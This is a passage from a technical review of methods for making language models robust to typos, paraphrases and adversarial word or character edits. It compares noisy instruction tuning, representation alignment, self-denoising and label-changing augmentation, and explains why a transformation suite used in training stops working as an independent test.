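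The correlations are also less certain than their significance tests suggest. Each of the 32 points on IMDB combines one of four models with one of eight transformations, so the points are not independent. Measuring learnability at a single value of *p*, which takes much less computation, gave unstable results. On IMDB, the correlation with the change in accuracy was −0.64 when *p* was 2% but only −0.16 when it was 5%. All the tasks had two labels, and the models date from 2019 or earlier, so it is unknown whether learnability predicts anything about prompted models.

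### Training on altered instructions

Adding noise to the examples that teach a large language model to follow instructions is equivalent to adding typos to labelled reviews. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested this with about 123,000 instructions and four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions but left the correct responses unchanged. Most of these changes affected 25% of the words. In different runs, they altered none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the instructions.

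The table compares the accuracy of models trained on clean instructions with that of models trained on altered ones, tested on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In both cases, the functions altered every test instruction.

| Model | MMLU, clean training | MMLU, altered training | BBH, clean training | BBH, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
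| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Training on altered text helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but usually by less than a point, and most of the score drop remained. For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, the drop from clean to altered test instructions shrank only from 6.7 points to 5.8. This was the largest gain on MMLU. The model's accuracy on clean instructions also rose, from 78.1% to 78.6%.

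On the altered BBH test, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.2 points higher after training on altered instructions than after training on clean ones, but both scores were below the 54.9% it achieved before any instruction training. Training on altered instructions therefore avoided most of the loss of robustness caused by clean instructions, but did not make the model more robust than it was at the start.

Some of the remaining drop may be impossible to fix. In one BBH task, the model has to pick the sentence with the correct adjective order. One function deleted "sentence" and "order" from the question, and another replaced "correct" with "following". Llama 3.1 70B got both versions wrong after training on altered instructions, but a person might too, because neither question makes clear what to look for. The model correctly answered a misspelled version ("Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order").

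The results on GSM8K maths problems are not usable. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from about 80% on clean instructions to 13% when the functions altered a quarter of the instructions, then rose to about 45% when they altered all of them, although more noise should not help. The scores on altered data are nearly proportional to the share of instructions altered, as if the scoring software had counted correct answers only on the altered instructions.

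Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled every word of the training instructions for Llama 3.1 8B. This version scored 62.3% on the clean BBH test, compared with 60.9% after training on the original instructions. They suggest that heavy noise discourages a model from relying on particular wordings. The gain is too small to support much of an explanation, since repeated runs varied by more than a point. The result does show that a model can learn a good deal from the inputs and responses alone when the instructions are scrambled.

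### Aligning the two versions and repairing the prompt

Adding altered examples to the training data teaches a model the right answer to the original and altered versions separately. A developer can also train the model to treat the two versions alike. Zhang and colleagues suggested that making the model's internal representations of them more similar would make a change harder for the model to detect, and might therefore make the model more robust.

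Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested a method of this kind on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They collected about 2,900 pairs of clean and altered texts, then trained a small set of added weights to bring the model's representation of each altered text, about halfway through its layers, as close as possible to that of the clean version.

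They compared this with several ways of repairing the instruction before the model uses it. Self-denoising gives the model the altered instruction and three example repairs, and prompts it to restore the original wording. This step can be repeated up to five times, and developers can also fine-tune the model for it. Perplexity smoothing replaces words so that a language model assigns the instruction a higher probability. In the last method, the model writes five versions of the instruction, and the majority answer is used.

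The tests covered grammar, sentiment and inference. For each instruction, an attack searched for the word swaps (TextFooler) or character edits (DeepWordBug) that lowered accuracy most. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy and the average accuracy with unchanged instructions.

| Method | Drop from word swaps | Drop from character edits | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | 80.1% |
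| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| Majority of five versions | 13.0% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Aligned representations | 11.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 80.0% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 12.5% | 1.5% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned, repeated self-denoising | 7.2% | 3.0% | 79.1% |

Aligning the representations removed about a third of the average drop. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion, but Agrawal and colleagues did not check whether the changes had become harder to spot. Fine-tuned self-denoising removed 59% of the drop. These gains are much larger than those from noisy instruction training, but the two experiments are hard to compare because Agrawal and colleagues used attacks that search for the most damaging edits, so there was a larger drop to recover.

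No method lowered scores on clean instructions by more than one point. Fine-tuned self-denoising lowered them the most, perhaps because it sometimes "repaired" instructions that were already correct. It also needs up to five extra calls to the model before the task begins. A developer can repair an instruction once and reuse it for thousands of questions, but repairing users' own messages would delay the response to each one.

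Longer outputs need a different measure of sameness, because a summary can stay almost unchanged overall and still get one crucial fact wrong. The method in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, splits the summaries of a clean and an altered article into segments at punctuation marks and matches each segment with its closest counterparts. If the *n* segments differ in meaning from their matches by $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, the training penalty is

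$$\bar d + \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_n}\right)}{\beta}.$$

The first part is the average difference. The second approximates the largest difference, so a single badly altered segment still results in a large penalty. The approximation gets closer as the constant *β* increases. The full training objective also includes the ordinary loss on the reference summary and a penalty that keeps the model's weights close to their original values.

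Li and colleagues compared this method with two older ones, R3F and SMART, which require consistency over the whole output. After the new training, typos, synonyms and paraphrases in biomedical articles lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score by an average of 7.5%, compared with 13.0% after R3F and 12.4% after SMART. Nearly all the advantage came from paraphrases, which lowered the score by 9.0%, compared with 22.2% after SMART. For typos, the drops were 8.0% and 8.9%. However, the summaries of clean and altered articles were slightly less similar in meaning than with either older method, although the new penalty is meant to increase this similarity.

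The paper's headline result, an 81% smaller drop than SMART for an older model on news articles, is also overstated. The three drops listed for the new method average 0.26%, but the paper reports an average of 0.12%. Counting two of the three as small improvements, which cancel part of the third, gives the reported figure. Treating all three as changes of unknown direction, as in the paper's heading, makes the average 60% smaller than SMART's. Both methods lost less than 1% of their score. The main results also omit a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so they cannot show how much consistency training improves on it.

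### Changes that the training did not include

Users make errors that no developer anticipated, so gains on unfamiliar changes matter most. In the 2018 translation experiments, training on keyboard typos did not help with real misspellings. Retraining on Wikipedia edits raised scores on edited passages but mostly lowered them on the originals. The newer studies of instruction-tuned models provide limited evidence about unfamiliar changes. Alajrami and colleagues tested their models on the same six functions that they used for training. Agrawal and colleagues tested on new tasks, but with the same two attacks that they had used to produce training examples. Li and colleagues applied the same kinds of change throughout.

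Li and colleagues tested whether robustness transfers to new subject matter. After training on news articles, the older model lost 6.6% of its score on paraphrased biomedical articles, compared with 13.9% with SMART. So robustness to one kind of change can carry over to other types of documents.

The best sign of transfer to a new kind of change comes from the version of self-denoising that involved no training. The three examples in its prompt all showed word swaps, such as "condemns" for "sentences", yet it reduced the drop in scores caused by character edits from 7.7% to 1.6%. The models could presumably already correct spelling. Fine-tuning made them better at repairing word swaps but worse at repairing character edits, which then lowered scores by 3.0%. Training on particular changes may therefore weaken a more general ability, although the difference is small.

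### Training that changes the labels

Most augmentation keeps the original label, which limits how different the new examples can be. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) explores transformations that change the label in a known way. One kind turns a text into an example of another class. For example, changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza" changes the label from positive to negative. Another kind mixes two texts and divides the label between them. If a 60-word article about surfing is joined to a 40-word article about machine learning, the new label is 60% surfing and 40% machine learning. A variant shuffles the sentences of the two articles together, and an adaptive version mixes the classes the model currently confuses most.

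The experiments trained BERT on six datasets with 10, 200 or 2,500 original examples per class. The table gives accuracy on clean text for three of the datasets and shows only the best method for each kind of augmentation.

| Dataset and examples per class | No augmentation | Labels preserved | Labels changed or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 10 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| News topics, 2,500 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
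| Yahoo questions, 10 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Yahoo questions, 2,500 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| Film reviews, 10 | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| Film reviews, 2,500 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 90.9 |

Both kinds of augmentation helped a lot when there were only ten examples per class. With 2,500 per class, the gains were below one point, and label-preserving augmentation slightly lowered accuracy on the Yahoo questions and film reviews. Augmentation is most useful when training data is scarce, and an instruction-tuned model has usually been trained on so much text that it benefits less.

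The advantage of changing or mixing labels over preserving them is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the table reports the best of seven methods that change or mix labels but the best of only two that preserve them.

Models that were more accurate on clean text were not reliably more robust. The experiments used three attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, on models trained with ten examples per class. The best label-changing methods improved resistance by an average of 4%, while the best label-preserving ones reduced it by 1%. For sentiment models, accuracy and resistance were slightly negatively correlated (−0.28). The label-preserving set included several typo functions, so training on random typos did not prepare these models for typos an attack selected.

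### Why a suite used for training is no longer an independent test

After a developer trains a model on a suite of transformations, a high score on that suite may show only that the model has learned how those transformations alter text. For example, a test on keyboard typos alone would have suggested that Belinkov and Bisk's retrained translation system had almost solved the problem, but retraining had not improved its handling of real misspellings.

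Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this danger is greatest for the most artificial transformations. Leetspeak was the easiest change to spot, and training raised scores most on the changes that were easiest to spot. A leetspeak function may use a fixed table in which "3" always stands for "e", and a model can learn that table without getting better at reading unfamiliar spellings.

To keep a test independent of the training data, a tester needs to hold out whole functions, along with any others that draw on the same resources. Two synonym functions that both use WordNet will make many of the same odd substitutions, and two misspelling functions may share a list. Applying the training functions to new texts is not enough, because the model has already learned those functions. Changing the random seed is not enough either, because it only moves the same kind of typo to different letters.

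A suite also loses some of its independence even if a developer uses it only to choose between repair methods. The winning method will have won partly because it happened to suit the suite's functions, so its score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Outside testers have a harder problem, because companies rarely publish their training data and the code of most transformation libraries is public. A tester therefore can't know whether a company has already trained its model on the output of those libraries. Testing on newly collected errors from real users avoids this problem.

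Suppose a developer uses a function to add keyboard typos to a film-review classifier's training data. Before this training, such typos lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6 points and real misspellings lowered it by 5. Afterwards, the typos lower it by 1 point, but misspellings still lower it by 5. The classifier has learned to handle the function's typos but is no better for customers who misspell words. If accuracy on clean reviews has also fallen by a point, most customers are worse off.
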